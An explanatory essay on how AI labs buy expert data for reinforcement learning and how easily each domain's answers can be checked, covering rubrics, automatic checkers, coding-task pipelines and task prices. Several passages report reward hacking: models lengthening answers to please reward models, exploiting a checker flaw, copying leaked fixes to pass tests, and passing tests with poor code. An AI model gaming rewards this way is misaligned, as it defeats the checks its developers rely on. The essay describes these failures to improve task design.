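# How the verifiability of a domain shapes where AI labs spend on expert data

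## What expert data is and how a model learns from it

Expert data is material that people with professional or advanced academic knowledge make for training or testing AI models. A programmer who writes a coding problem and the tests for its solution produces expert data, and so does a physician who lists what a safe reply to a patient must contain. The buyers are AI labs, which build the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Labs do some of this work in-house and buy much of the rest from intermediaries such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit and manage the experts. There are no good statistics on the trade, but The Verge's report *Feeding the machine* gives rough estimates from investors and insiders of more than $10 billion for 2025.

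A language model begins with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The Chinese lab DeepSeek pretrained the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Experts wrote some of that text, but not for the model. A pretrained model continues text fluently, but that is a different skill from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed how different the two skills are by giving OpenAI's GPT-3 further training. People preferred the answers of a further-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

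Labs use expert data mainly in this later stage, post-training. One way is demonstration, where a person writes a good answer and the model learns to imitate it. The other is reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and its training depends on their scores.

### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, each consisting of a prompt and a way to grade attempts at it. A grader gives each attempt a score, called the reward. A single attempt at a task, together with its reward, is called a scored attempt. Training then changes the model so that attempts with high rewards become more likely to recur and those with low rewards become less likely.

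Some tasks also need an environment, which is the simulated software or files the model works in. Barber and Denain, who collected input from 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel. The prompt is to build a pivot table of revenue by region. The model works in the spreadsheet, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. Most mathematics problems need no environment because the model has no tools to operate.

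How a reward turns into learning is easiest to see in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek paper that gives the procedure in full. For each question the model makes 16 attempts. The training program takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for the group of 16, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question, so a useful task is one the model gets right on only some of its attempts.

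The procedure requires many attempts. To train an experimental model called R1-Zero, DeepSeek used 32 questions at each step, with 16 attempts per question, and ran 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. A person who took five minutes to mark each one would need more than 200 working years. So people cannot supply the reward by reading attempts one at a time, and the practical problem is how to use a limited amount of human judgement to score millions of them.

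### Where the reward comes from

The oldest common approach is to collect preference labels, which are people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Ouyang and colleagues mention the prompt "Write a story about a wise frog", and no program can decide whether a frog story is any good. For prompts like this, the model wrote several responses and a contractor ranked between four and nine of them. Ranking is efficient because an ordering of nine responses contains 36 pairwise judgements. The researchers then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the contractors' choices. It gives each response a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when they differ by one.

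From then on, the reward model scored the answers. The 31,000 prompts that OpenAI used for reinforcement learning had no human labels. The method works in any domain where somebody can recognise the better answer, but the signal is noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models also tend to pick up on superficial features such as length and formatting, so a model in training can raise its score by writing longer answers. Earning a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require is called reward hacking.

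An automatic checker is a program that decides whether an attempt is right, without judgement from a person or another model. For an algebra problem, the model puts its final answer in a box, and the checker compares it with a reference answer, which is already known to be right. A match earns 1 and anything else earns 0. For code, the task might be a piece of software with a bug and a set of failing tests. The model edits the software, the checker runs the tests, and the attempt succeeds if they pass.

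In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model trains on rewards from an automatic checker or from a match with a known answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for post-training. *Tulu 3* used about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with a constraint that a program could check, and gave 10 points for a correct response and none otherwise. It also tested adding a reward model's score, but this made the results noisier, and the checker alone did better.

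People still had to write the algebra problem, work out its answer, and write the tests. The checker only saves people from reading the model's attempts, but the figures for R1-Zero suggest that this reading would have taken nearly all the hours of human work.

Much professional work falls between the frog story and the algebra problem, because one answer can be plainly better than another although no program can check which is better. For this work, labs use rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for what a response to a given prompt should and should not contain. A language model called a model grader applies the rubric. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical test set from OpenAI. One HealthBench question is about an unresponsive neighbour. A response earns credit for advice to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform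 CPR, and there are 16 further criteria.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a grader that marks each criterion in a rubric as met or not met. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and "pitfalls", which are errors to avoid, 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, a response that meets the essential criterion and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66.

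RLVR is a special case of this formula, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, with a single criterion that a program checks. In both methods, an expert works once on each task and the grader can then score any number of attempts, but the scores are not equally trustworthy. A program that runs tests applies them mechanically, though the tests may miss errors. A model grader has to interpret phrases such as "explains the risk clearly", and it may do so badly. A model in training may also find wording that satisfies the grader but would not satisfy a physician.

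### How the need for people changed

Chatbot training in 2022 and 2023 relied on preference labels in every domain. Ouyang and colleagues found that classification and question answering, which are comparatively easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI used about 40 contractors for the labelling and chose them with a screening test for careful labelling and sensitivity to harmful content, rather than by profession. As the models improved, these skills were no longer enough, because judging medical advice, for example, takes medical training. One sign of the change came in early 2024, when Scale AI asked Mercor, then a small recruiting firm, for 1,200 software engineers, according to *Feeding the machine*.

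In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, which it had trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, while its predecessor GPT-4o solved 12%. The announcement does not describe the training data, but Barber and Denain describe it as mathematics and coding problems with verifiable answers. Consistent with this, human raters preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some tasks in ordinary language.

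In January 2025 DeepSeek published the details that OpenAI had withheld. Its R1-Zero model, which had no human demonstrations between pretraining and reinforcement learning, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition. The reinforcement learning data for the finished model, R1, included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles, all with answers that a program could check. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that the most important factors were hard questions, "a reliable verifier" and enough computing power, not large-scale human annotation.

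Human work in mathematics and code shrank a great deal, but it did not disappear. The questions included exam and competition problems, so people with expert knowledge had already done much of the work, for other purposes and at no cost to DeepSeek. The original tests for many of the programming problems were not public, so DeepSeek had a model write new ones, then used solutions already known to be correct to throw out the faulty tests. People also rewrote samples of R1-Zero's reasoning into a more natural style and checked the further examples that a model produced from them.

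The method did not work well outside those fields. For general requests, DeepSeek used reward models that it had trained on ranked or labelled responses. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. For tasks with no dependable reward, such as writing, it had people create demonstrations instead.

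Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this a verification gap in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics. Rubrics began as a way to evaluate models, but researchers increasingly used them as rewards to fill the gap. Labs' orders for data followed this shift. People in the data industry told The Verge in 2025 that labs were ordering tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, and that one rubric could easily take ten hours or more to refine. Labs were also buying environments for office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records, and several of Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price at roughly $200 to $2,000 per task. By 2026 DeepSeek had divided its own post-training by how easily answers could be verified. *DeepSeek-V4* used rule-based checkers and tests where verification was easy. For harder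 cases, it used rubrics with a model grader, in place of the extensive human annotation that reward models had needed.

### The hypothesis and its three readings

This history suggests the hypothesis that, because automatic checkers reduce the need for expert labour in mathematics and code, that labour should concentrate in medicine, law and writing, where supervision is weakest. Supervision is stronger the more closely the reward tracks real quality. A reward can be weak because it is noisy, so that the same answer might score well one day and badly the next. It can also leave out something that matters, or be easy to earn by reward hacking.

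The reasoning is sensible but not conclusive. If one checked task can train a model through thousands of attempts, then an hour of a programmer's time produces more improvement than it used to, and a lab might respond by buying more of those hours. Vendors told The Verge that software engineering was still their largest field in 2025, so the hypothesis at least needs testing.

Testing it requires defining what it means for expert labour to be "concentrated" in a domain. That could mean the total money labs spend there, the expert hours behind each scored attempt, or an expert's hourly pay. These measures can rank domains differently, as an invented example shows. Suppose a lab buys 10,000 coding tasks that take five hours each, at $100 an hour, and uses each task for 1,000 attempts. It also buys 1,000 medical rubrics that take ten hours each, at $150 an hour, and uses each for 200 attempts,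 because the model starts to exploit the grader if training goes on longer. The lab spends $5 million on code and $1.5 million on medicine, so its expert labour is concentrated in code by total money. But each coding attempt uses 18 seconds of expert time and each medical attempt uses three minutes, so medicine is ten times as labour-intensive by hours per attempt.

Medicine also has the higher hourly pay in this example, though the reason may have little to do with supervision. An expert's rate depends heavily on what they could earn elsewhere. If the lab hired senior programmers at $200 an hour, hourly pay would be higher for code, but the expert hours spent on each attempt would not change.

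## Judging how much of a domain can be checked automatically

To find out whether expert labour goes where supervision is weakest, we first need to identify where it is weak, and profession is a poor guide to that. A physician might answer an exam question, calculate a dose and talk to a frightened patient in the same morning. A program can mark the first two but is little help with the third. It therefore makes more sense to classify tasks, rather than professions, by how hard it is to tell a good attempt from a bad one.

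### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei compares how hard it is to check a solution with how hard it is to produce one. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check, a gap Wei calls an asymmetry of verification. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found traces of the asymmetry when language models did the checking. Relative to how well they solved the problems, models were better at judging Sudoku solutions than matrix products, where checking offers no shortcut.

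Preparation can widen the gap between how hard a task is to solve and how easy it is to check. Checking an answer to a competition problem is trivial with an answer key, and checking a program is quick if good tests already exist. Much expert data is preparation of this kind. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. For the prompt "Name a Dutch soccer player", a grader can check many answers against a list of famous players, but still has to look up anyone who is not on it.

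Verifier's law is Wei's claim that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei also predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify in Wei's sense when it meets five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check closely tracks the solution's quality, and the check can rank solutions rather than only pass or fail them.

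Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks and that nearly all popular benchmarks meet the first four conditions. But that leaves few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison, and researchers tend to pick tasks they can score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, advises readers to make a task verifiable whenever they can, and its author chose most of its tasks partly for that reason. The "law" is better treated as a rule of thumb, and some of its conditions matter more than others.

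Agreement is the hardest condition to supply by spending money. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides the obstacles to a perfect answer into two parts:

1 − R = resolvable gap + subjective gap

Here R is the share of the uncertainty about the right output that the prompt removes. For a formal proof or a sum, R is 1. For a diagnosis, the prompt may lack a blood test result, but somebody could run the test and resolve that uncertainty. For creative writing and open-ended advice, some of the uncertainty depends on the reader's taste or circumstances, and no further information removes it. Majumdar notes that the best scores on most writing benchmarks have levelled off well below the maximum, while the mathematics benchmarks that have levelled off did so near a perfect score. This fits the theory, although unreliable grading of the writing could produce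 the same plateau. Agreement does not require a single right answer. Thousands of different programs can pass the same tests, and Majumdar counts them as equivalent.

Checking quickly and at scale is mostly a matter of cost. At one second per check, R1-Zero's 5.3 million scored attempts would take one machine two months and a thousand machines an hour and a half. At ten minutes per check, the thousand machines would need about five weeks, which is expensive but possible. More machines would not help check the bison diet, because that requires human volunteers and years of waiting.

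The low-noise condition needs refining. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of grading errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a model still improved from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with clean rewards. A different model collapsed when they reversed 30%, so not every model tolerates this much error. In another experiment, the checker consistently rewarded wrong answers that used the word "python". The model could learn to exploit this fault, which it could not do with random errors, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

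A graded reward is useful but not necessary, since R1-Zero learned from rewards of only 0 and 1. Partial credit is likely to matter more for long answers, because a pass-or-fail check gives an answer with one mistake the same score as one that is wrong throughout.

### Six tasks compared

The table applies these conditions to six pieces of professional work.

| Task | What the grader can check | Grader | What escapes the check |
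|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results | Proof checker | Whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended |
| Bug fix with tests | The failing tests now pass and the others still do | Test suite | Faults that no test covers, and whether the code is easy to maintain |
| Diagnosis with a known answer | The disease named matches the confirmed one | Model grader with a reference answer | Whether the questions and tests that led there were sound |
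| Advice to a patient | The listed facts and warnings appear, and the listed errors do not | Model grader with a rubric | Dangers that nobody listed, and whether this patient can follow the advice |
| Contract revision | Required clauses are present, and defined terms and cross-references are consistent | Program for the form, model grader for listed legal points | Whether the wording protects the client and the other side would sign it |
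| Short story | Length, required elements and forbidden words | Program | Whether the story is any good |

Even the formal proof has an entry in the last column. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written in Lean's formal language, but a person or a model must first translate the original problem into that language. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. An expert may therefore spend more time on the statement than on the proof.

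In diagnosis, the automatic check covers only the result, not the steps that led to it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that a grader that scores only the final action can reward a procedure that would fail on a slightly different patient. For example, a model might guess the most common cause of chest pain without ruling out the most dangerous one. The guess would often be right, and the model would receive the full reward each time it was.

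Advice to a patient is harder to check because an answer can be partly right. Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, tried to give partial credit with a program that uses a standard medical vocabulary to extract the concepts from an answer and from a reference answer, then scores how much the two sets overlap. The program costs little to run and scores consistently, but an answer with one wrong drug can still share nearly all its concepts with the reference answer. Tanna and Jindal therefore added a model grader to judge safety and evidence, which the overlap score cannot measure.

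A more ambitious check for contracts is still mainly a proposal. *Closing the Loop* (2026) argues that a language model should propose each step of a legal analysis and a formal verifier should accept or reject it, as with mathematical proofs. Such a verifier might catch a clause that contradicts a statute. It would have more trouble with "reasonable efforts", a phrase lawyers often choose because it leaves room for argument. For the short story, a program can check every requirement in the assignment without assessing whether the story is worth reading.

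The table gives one task for each kind of work, but every profession includes several kinds. Many tasks in medicine are as easy to check as algebra. In a training run that *Medmarks* describes, the model earned a point for choosing the correct option in a medical examination question. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) covers medical calculations, where a program can check the final number. Software work, meanwhile, includes design questions, such as whether a company should split its payment system into separate services. A test suite can't determine the answer, which may not be clear for years.

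In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) looked for this mixture across the US economy by having a language model rate 17,951 job tasks on how feasible it would be to train AI to do them with reinforcement learning. Among the tasks that do not need a human body, ease of verification averaged 5.2 out of 10, and the middle half of the tasks ranged from 3 to 7. Computer and mathematical occupations had the highest overall feasibility, at 56.1 out of 100, with office and administrative work close behind at 53.2. The same task could score differently in different jobs. Drafting letters is mostly routine for a legal secretary, but for a chief executive it can be a strategic decision. The ratings are a language model's estimates, and nobody has tested them by training on the tasks, but two other models produced very similar rankings of occupations.

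### Reference answers beyond mathematics and code

A reference answer lets a language model check questions that have one right answer but many ways of wording it. A rule that searches for "heart attack" will reject "myocardial infarction", but a language model can recognise that they mean the same thing. The model only has to decide whether two answers agree, which is much easier than working out the diagnosis.

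In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a model in this way on university examination questions. They started with 638,000 multiple-choice questions that experts had already written, with answers, for real examinations. The questions covered at least 48 subjects, and medicine, law and economics were among the most common. The researchers removed the wrong options so that the model had to write its own answer, and kept the right option as the reference. They estimated that simple rules could check only 45.4% of such questions. Even in mathematics, simple rules could check only 60.3% of problems, because many answers were not single numbers.

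The grader read the question, the reference answer and the last step of the model's response, then decided whether the two answers matched. Su and colleagues first used a grader with 72 billion parameters, then trained one with 7 billion parameters on 160,000 of its judgements. The model being graded answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training. Training with a rule that looked for the reference text in the response raised this to 26.3% at best, and training with the smaller grader raised it to 31.2%.

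The gap widened as the number of training questions rose from 20,000 to 100,000. The model trained with the rule fell from 26.2% to 16.9%, while the model trained with the grader rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. Using the grader's confidence as a graded reward, instead of a yes or no, made little difference in mathematics. In the other subjects, it added about four percentage points with one training algorithm and nothing with another.

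The 72-billion-parameter model that taught the small grader also marked the final test, which weakens the experiment. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of GPT-4o, but two models can make the same mistakes. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence because it compares models' verdicts with human marking of 800 responses. Given the reference answer, recent models, even small ones, agreed with a human marker about as well as two human markers agreed with each other. Without the reference, much larger models did worse, mostly because they accepted wrong answers. On mathematics problems, DeepSeek-V3's agreement with the correct verdicts was 0.98 with the reference and 0.72 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

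These results apply only to questions with a unique answer, and many exam questions have one only because they list options. Without its options, "Which of these is a risk factor for stroke?" has many right answers. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from two well-known tests, they had to discard more than half of the questions as too vague or as having several right answers, and the remainder leaned towards science and engineering. Su and colleagues converted a whole collection of exams, so many of their questions may have the same defect. Keeping the options causes a different problem. Chandak and colleagues trained a model to answer from the options alone, and on one test it was right 41% of the time, where guessing would give 10%. The check is still perfectly accurate, but a model can pass it without the knowledge that the question was meant to test.

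Some professional decisions are recorded but have no single correct answer. Chen, Franco Valiente and colleagues (2026) used the records of 950 patients at the University of California, San Francisco, in *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning*. Their model starts with a one-line summary of the patient, requests further details from the record, and then recommends a first treatment. A model grader compares the whole attempt with the oncologist's decision and reasoning. It gives up to five points each for gathering information, choosing the treatment and reasoning. The reward is the total divided by 15, minus penalties for badly formed requests or a missing recommendation.

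Training raised the average reward of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.34 to 0.61, above the 0.51 of the much larger GPT-5.2. Four oncologists then worked through 34 of the cases in the same way and scored 0.573, compared with 0.600 for the trained model. This is too few cases to show that the model is a better oncologist, and the result raises a doubt about the reward. The oncologists' treatment choices earned only 2.9 points out of 5, probably partly because two good doctors can choose differently for the same patient. The grader could give substantial credit for an equivalent treatment, but it still measured closeness to one doctor's decision. A lab that wanted a stronger reward would have to pay several oncologists to say which other treatments were acceptable.

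### A seller's estimate

Few people have tried to estimate how much expert work a program can check. *90% of human expertise is not verifiable*, from Pareto, a company that supplies expert data to AI labs, estimates that roughly 90% of expert work depends on human judgement with subjective criteria. Even in mathematics and code, it estimates that only about 20% of an expert's routine work can be checked deterministically. Pareto describes these figures as approximate averages from its own projects in healthcare, law, accounting, software engineering and data science. It does not explain how it calculated them, and because it sells human judgement, it benefits if labs believe that most work requires it.

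The 20% figure is still plausible as a description of a working week. Programmers spend much of their time deciding what to build, reading other people's code and finding out what users want, none of which comes with tests. *Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for generating checkers automatically, starts from the similar observation that most tasks collected from real use have no checker.

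The figure is less useful as a guide to what labs can train on. "Deterministically checkable" excludes answers that a model grader can match with a reference, and including them would add a good deal of medicine and law. Labs can also choose their tasks. If a fifth of programming is checkable, a lab can train on that fifth at enormous scale and hope that the skill carries over to the rest.

### When making a task checkable spoils it

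Labs want tasks that a grader can score reliably, so there is pressure to rewrite a task until it fits the grader. Pareto calls this over-specification and says it has turned many supposed tests of expert reasoning into exercises in following instructions. Suppose a lawyer writes the prompt "Revise this supply agreement to protect the buyer." Many different revisions would be good, so a reviewer asks for something easier to grade, and the lawyer changes the prompt to "In clause 9, raise the supplier's liability cap to $1 million, and add a 30-day notice period to clause 12." A program can now check the result almost perfectly, but the task no longer tests the hard part, which was noticing that clauses 9 and 12 were dangerous to the buyer.

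Added detail does this kind of harm when it makes decisions that the lawyer was supposed to make. If the original prompt did not say which country's law governed the agreement, adding that would only supply a fact that any lawyer would need. To catch the harmful additions, the expert can list the lawyer's decisions before anyone rewrites the prompt, then look for them in the new version. Another check is to give the new version to a capable person with no legal training. If that person passes, the task no longer tests legal judgement.

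The model's success rate can give a further clue. According to Pareto, labs often want tasks that a model completes in one to seven out of ten attempts, and in one data science project about 70% of the tasks needed adjusting to fit that range. If a contract task goes from two successes to seven after a rewrite, it is still in range, but somebody should find out which added sentence caused the improvement. A task with no successes is just as hard to interpret, because the model may lack the skill, or it may have done good work but saved it in a folder with the wrong name.

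The check for a rewritten task can also be too narrow and reject good work that its author did not foresee. The simplest test is to have a second expert do the original task independently and run the result through the grader. For models that carry out office tasks under a set of rules, *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) recommends a cheaper test, which is to run the model's attempts through the checker before training and look for legitimate actions that the checker refuses. In that project, the checker had marked 71 training attempts as successful but in breach of the rules, and in 26 of them it had refused an action that the task legitimately required.

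## What experts are still paid for in mathematics and code

An automatic checker grades the answers, but someone still has to make the task, and in software that can be expensive. Labs can turn the millions of bug fixes that programmers have published with tests into training tasks almost without human help, but they also pay outside companies hundreds or thousands of dollars for a single coding task. Much of that money pays people to find faults in the automatically produced tasks and to design tasks that no published bug fix can supply.

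### Turning a bug fix into a task

Coding tasks are usually built from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared piece of software. Many pull requests respond to an issue, a written report of a bug or a missing feature. The issue becomes the prompt, the software before the change becomes the environment, and the tests that came with the change become the grader. The programmer's fix serves as a reference solution and shows that the task is possible.

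In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) automated the whole process. They began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They kept the roughly 153,400 that resolved an issue, changed between 1 and 15 files, and added or altered tests.

The next step was to get the software running. An old version of a program may need particular versions of a dozen other programs. For earlier collections, engineers had done this setup by hand. Badertdinov and colleagues had a language model read each project's installation notes, write as many as three sets of instructions, and use the error messages to correct them. This got at least one task running in 31% of the projects.

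Finally, the pipeline ran the new tests before and after applying the programmer's fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, because otherwise a model could earn the reward by doing nothing. Every failing test had to pass after the fix, so that a correct solution would earn the reward, and tests that passed at the start had to keep passing. The 21,336 tasks that remained were fewer than 5% of the original pull requests, but no person had to examine them one by one.

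The method scales well. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) extended it to 20 programming languages and produced 32,079 tasks from 29.5 million pull requests. Using a model to install the software cost about nine cents per project, or $1,900 in all, and running the tests took about 26,400 hours of machine time. That is a few cents in model fees and less than an hour of computing per finished task.

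Labs work in much the same way. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub and says DeepSeek's own model set up their environments. *GLM-5* (2026), which describes another Chinese model, reports more than 10,000 tasks in nine programming languages. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, Kourabi and Patel (2026) expect that leading labs also create bugs on purpose. A model inserts an error into working code, and the pipeline keeps the result if at least one existing test now fails. They rank coding environments as the most sought after and believe that buyers are acquiring failed startups for their private code.

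### The faults that automation leaves in

Running the tests shows that one particular solution passes, but not that other good solutions would pass or that the prompt contains the information a model needs. For the first *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model to make these judgements using earlier human reviews of similar tasks. It agreed with the human reviewers 67% of the time on whether the tests were fair, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer. It agreed 79% of the time on whether the issue was clear, about the same as always giving the more common answer.

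Badertdinov and colleagues looked for faults in the *SWE-rebench V2* tasks by running seven models on 300 of them and examining what went wrong. Some tests required a function name that was missing from the issue. Other issues depended on a web page that the model could not open. The researchers then had a model label every task for such faults. In samples of each group, Google's Gemini solved 34% of the tasks labeled clean within three attempts, but only 4% of those labeled faulty.

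The researchers found the opposite fault in tasks built from pull requests that had no issue attached. A model had to write each prompt from the finished change, and 23% of a sample of 509 prompts gave away some of the solution. The researchers released more than 120,000 of these tasks as a lower-confidence collection.

A lab can tolerate some of this because models can often learn despite random errors in the reward. But a test that requires a name the task doesn't state produces the same error on every attempt, and the model can earn the reward only by guessing the name.

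Other loopholes come from the environment. A software project normally carries its full history, so a careless copy may include changes made after the bug report, including the fix. A model can then copy the fix and pass every test. It can also find the fix online if the environment has internet access. Barber and Denain's interviewees told them that resistance to reward hacking was the most important quality in a task, and one founder of a company that builds environments said it took many iterations to achieve. An engineer has to find high-scoring attempts that did not really solve the problem, close the loophole they used, and run the model again to see whether it finds another.

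### Setting the difficulty

A sound task can still be useless if it is too easy or too hard, since a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all pass or all fail. If a model solves a task with probability p and makes n independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and one failure is:

chance of a useful group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 16 attempts per group and a pass rate of 50%, nearly every group is useful. At a pass rate of 2%, only about 28% of groups are, and the rest waste computing time. Raising the number of attempts to 64 makes about 73% of groups useful, but each group then takes four times as much computing time. This helps explain why several of Barber and Denain's interviewees gave a minimum pass rate of 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

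Measuring a pass rate takes only computing time, but it can take an expert to tell whether a rate of zero means the task is hard or faulty. Running more attempts does not fully remove the doubt, since a model that solves a sound task 2% of the time will still fail all of 128 attempts about 8% of the time. One founder would accept a task with a pass rate of zero only if a second expert had solved it without seeing the author's solution. For a task that takes an engineer a day, this check takes another day.

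DeepSeek avoided that expense for a separate set of tasks by having a model write both the problems and the programs that checked the answers. One task was to plan a three-day trip within rules about budgets and restaurant ratings. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the lab kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417. This filter cheaply removes most impossible tasks, but it also removes difficult tasks that a human could have shown to be sound, and these may be the most useful for training the next model.

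Tasks also get easier for a model as it trains. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested including some tasks with a pass rate of zero, because the model may learn to solve them later, and discarding tasks once the rate reaches about 70%. A set of tasks therefore becomes less useful as models improve, even if every test still works. Labs have to keep replacing old tasks with harder ones, which take longer to write and to solve blind.

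Careful selection can waste a lot of expert work. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek collected about 200 tasks from more than 50 of its engineers to test its model on real engineering work, and kept 30 after quality filtering. If the tasks took equal time to prepare, DeepSeek used nearly seven tasks' worth of preparation time for each one it kept.

### What a task costs, and what it should cost

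Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, according to interviews that Barber and Denain published in January 2026. An especially complex software task could cost $20,000, but this was rare. Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal, in which only one lab gets the task, costs four or five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Environments can cost much more than tasks, but hundreds of tasks may share one. Kourabi and Patel put the price of a website replica at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned about $300,000 for a good replica of Slack, the workplace messaging program.

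If an engineer costs $100 an hour, $200 to $2,000 buys 2 to 20 hours. That money also has to cover the vendor's profit, the management of the experts and the tasks that fail quality control, so less time is left for writing a successful task.

Would it make sense for labs to pay more? Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argued that it would, by comparing the price of a task with the computing time that a lab spends on it. They assumed that a model would soon produce 500,000 tokens per attempt, make 64 attempts at each task, and meet the same task in five training runs:

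500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400

The $15 was what customers paid for the output of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. Erdil and colleagues used this price because a lab can't sell computing time that it spends on training. They argued that a lab that pairs a $100 task with $2,400 of computing saves a little on the task but risks wasting the computing. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task and rely more on full-time specialists than on cheap contractors or automatic generation.

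Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu wrote this for Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, so they had an interest in persuading labs to pay more. The total also depends heavily on their assumptions. They attribute the figure of 64 attempts to the training of DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 per question in its paper, which would reduce the total to $600. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast. At the 100,000 Mechanize was seeing at the time, still with 64 attempts, the total would be $480.

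*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for the computing on a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 attempts (64 in each of five runs) are well within that range, so the estimates differ almost entirely because Mechanize put the cost of one attempt at $7.50. That may be too high, since many training tasks need far fewer than 500,000 tokens and the price customers pay includes a profit margin. But a reader of the post objected that labs probably make about 10,000 attempts per task, which would make Redwood's estimate 10 to 100 times too low. None of the three had a lab's actual figures.

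Redwood nevertheless accepted in principle that a lab could reasonably spend about as much on a task, to within a factor of ten, as on the computing to train on it. Mechanize's argument is weaker where it assumes that cheap tasks are bad. Whether a task wastes computing depends on whether it is faulty, not on what it cost, and a pipeline may produce a sound one for a few cents. Paying an expert makes sense when the expert can find or prevent faults that the pipeline would miss.

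Mechanize's forecast has not held up well for training tasks. In *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, a later discussion among three Mechanize staff, one engineer said that labs buy training tasks cheaply and in very large numbers, but pay more per task for those used to test models. A lab may run the same test on hundreds of versions of a model, so a faulty test could mislead researchers many times. Erdil added that a typical training run uses each task perhaps a couple of times, because a model needs variety. The argument for expensive tasks is therefore stronger for testing than for training.

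### When passing the tests rewards bad engineering

Programmers usually add tests to a pull request to catch later changes that break the feature, not to judge someone else's implementation of it. As Erdil points out in the same discussion, a program can pass all of these tests and still be one that no maintainer would accept.

One of Erdil's examples is a pop-up window with a text box. A test opens the window, enters some text, clicks "save" and confirms that the text arrived. A real user may drag the mouse across the text to select it and let go just outside the window. Models often write code that treats this as a click outside the window, so the window closes and the text disappears. The test doesn't include this action, so a model that made the mistake would still receive the full reward.

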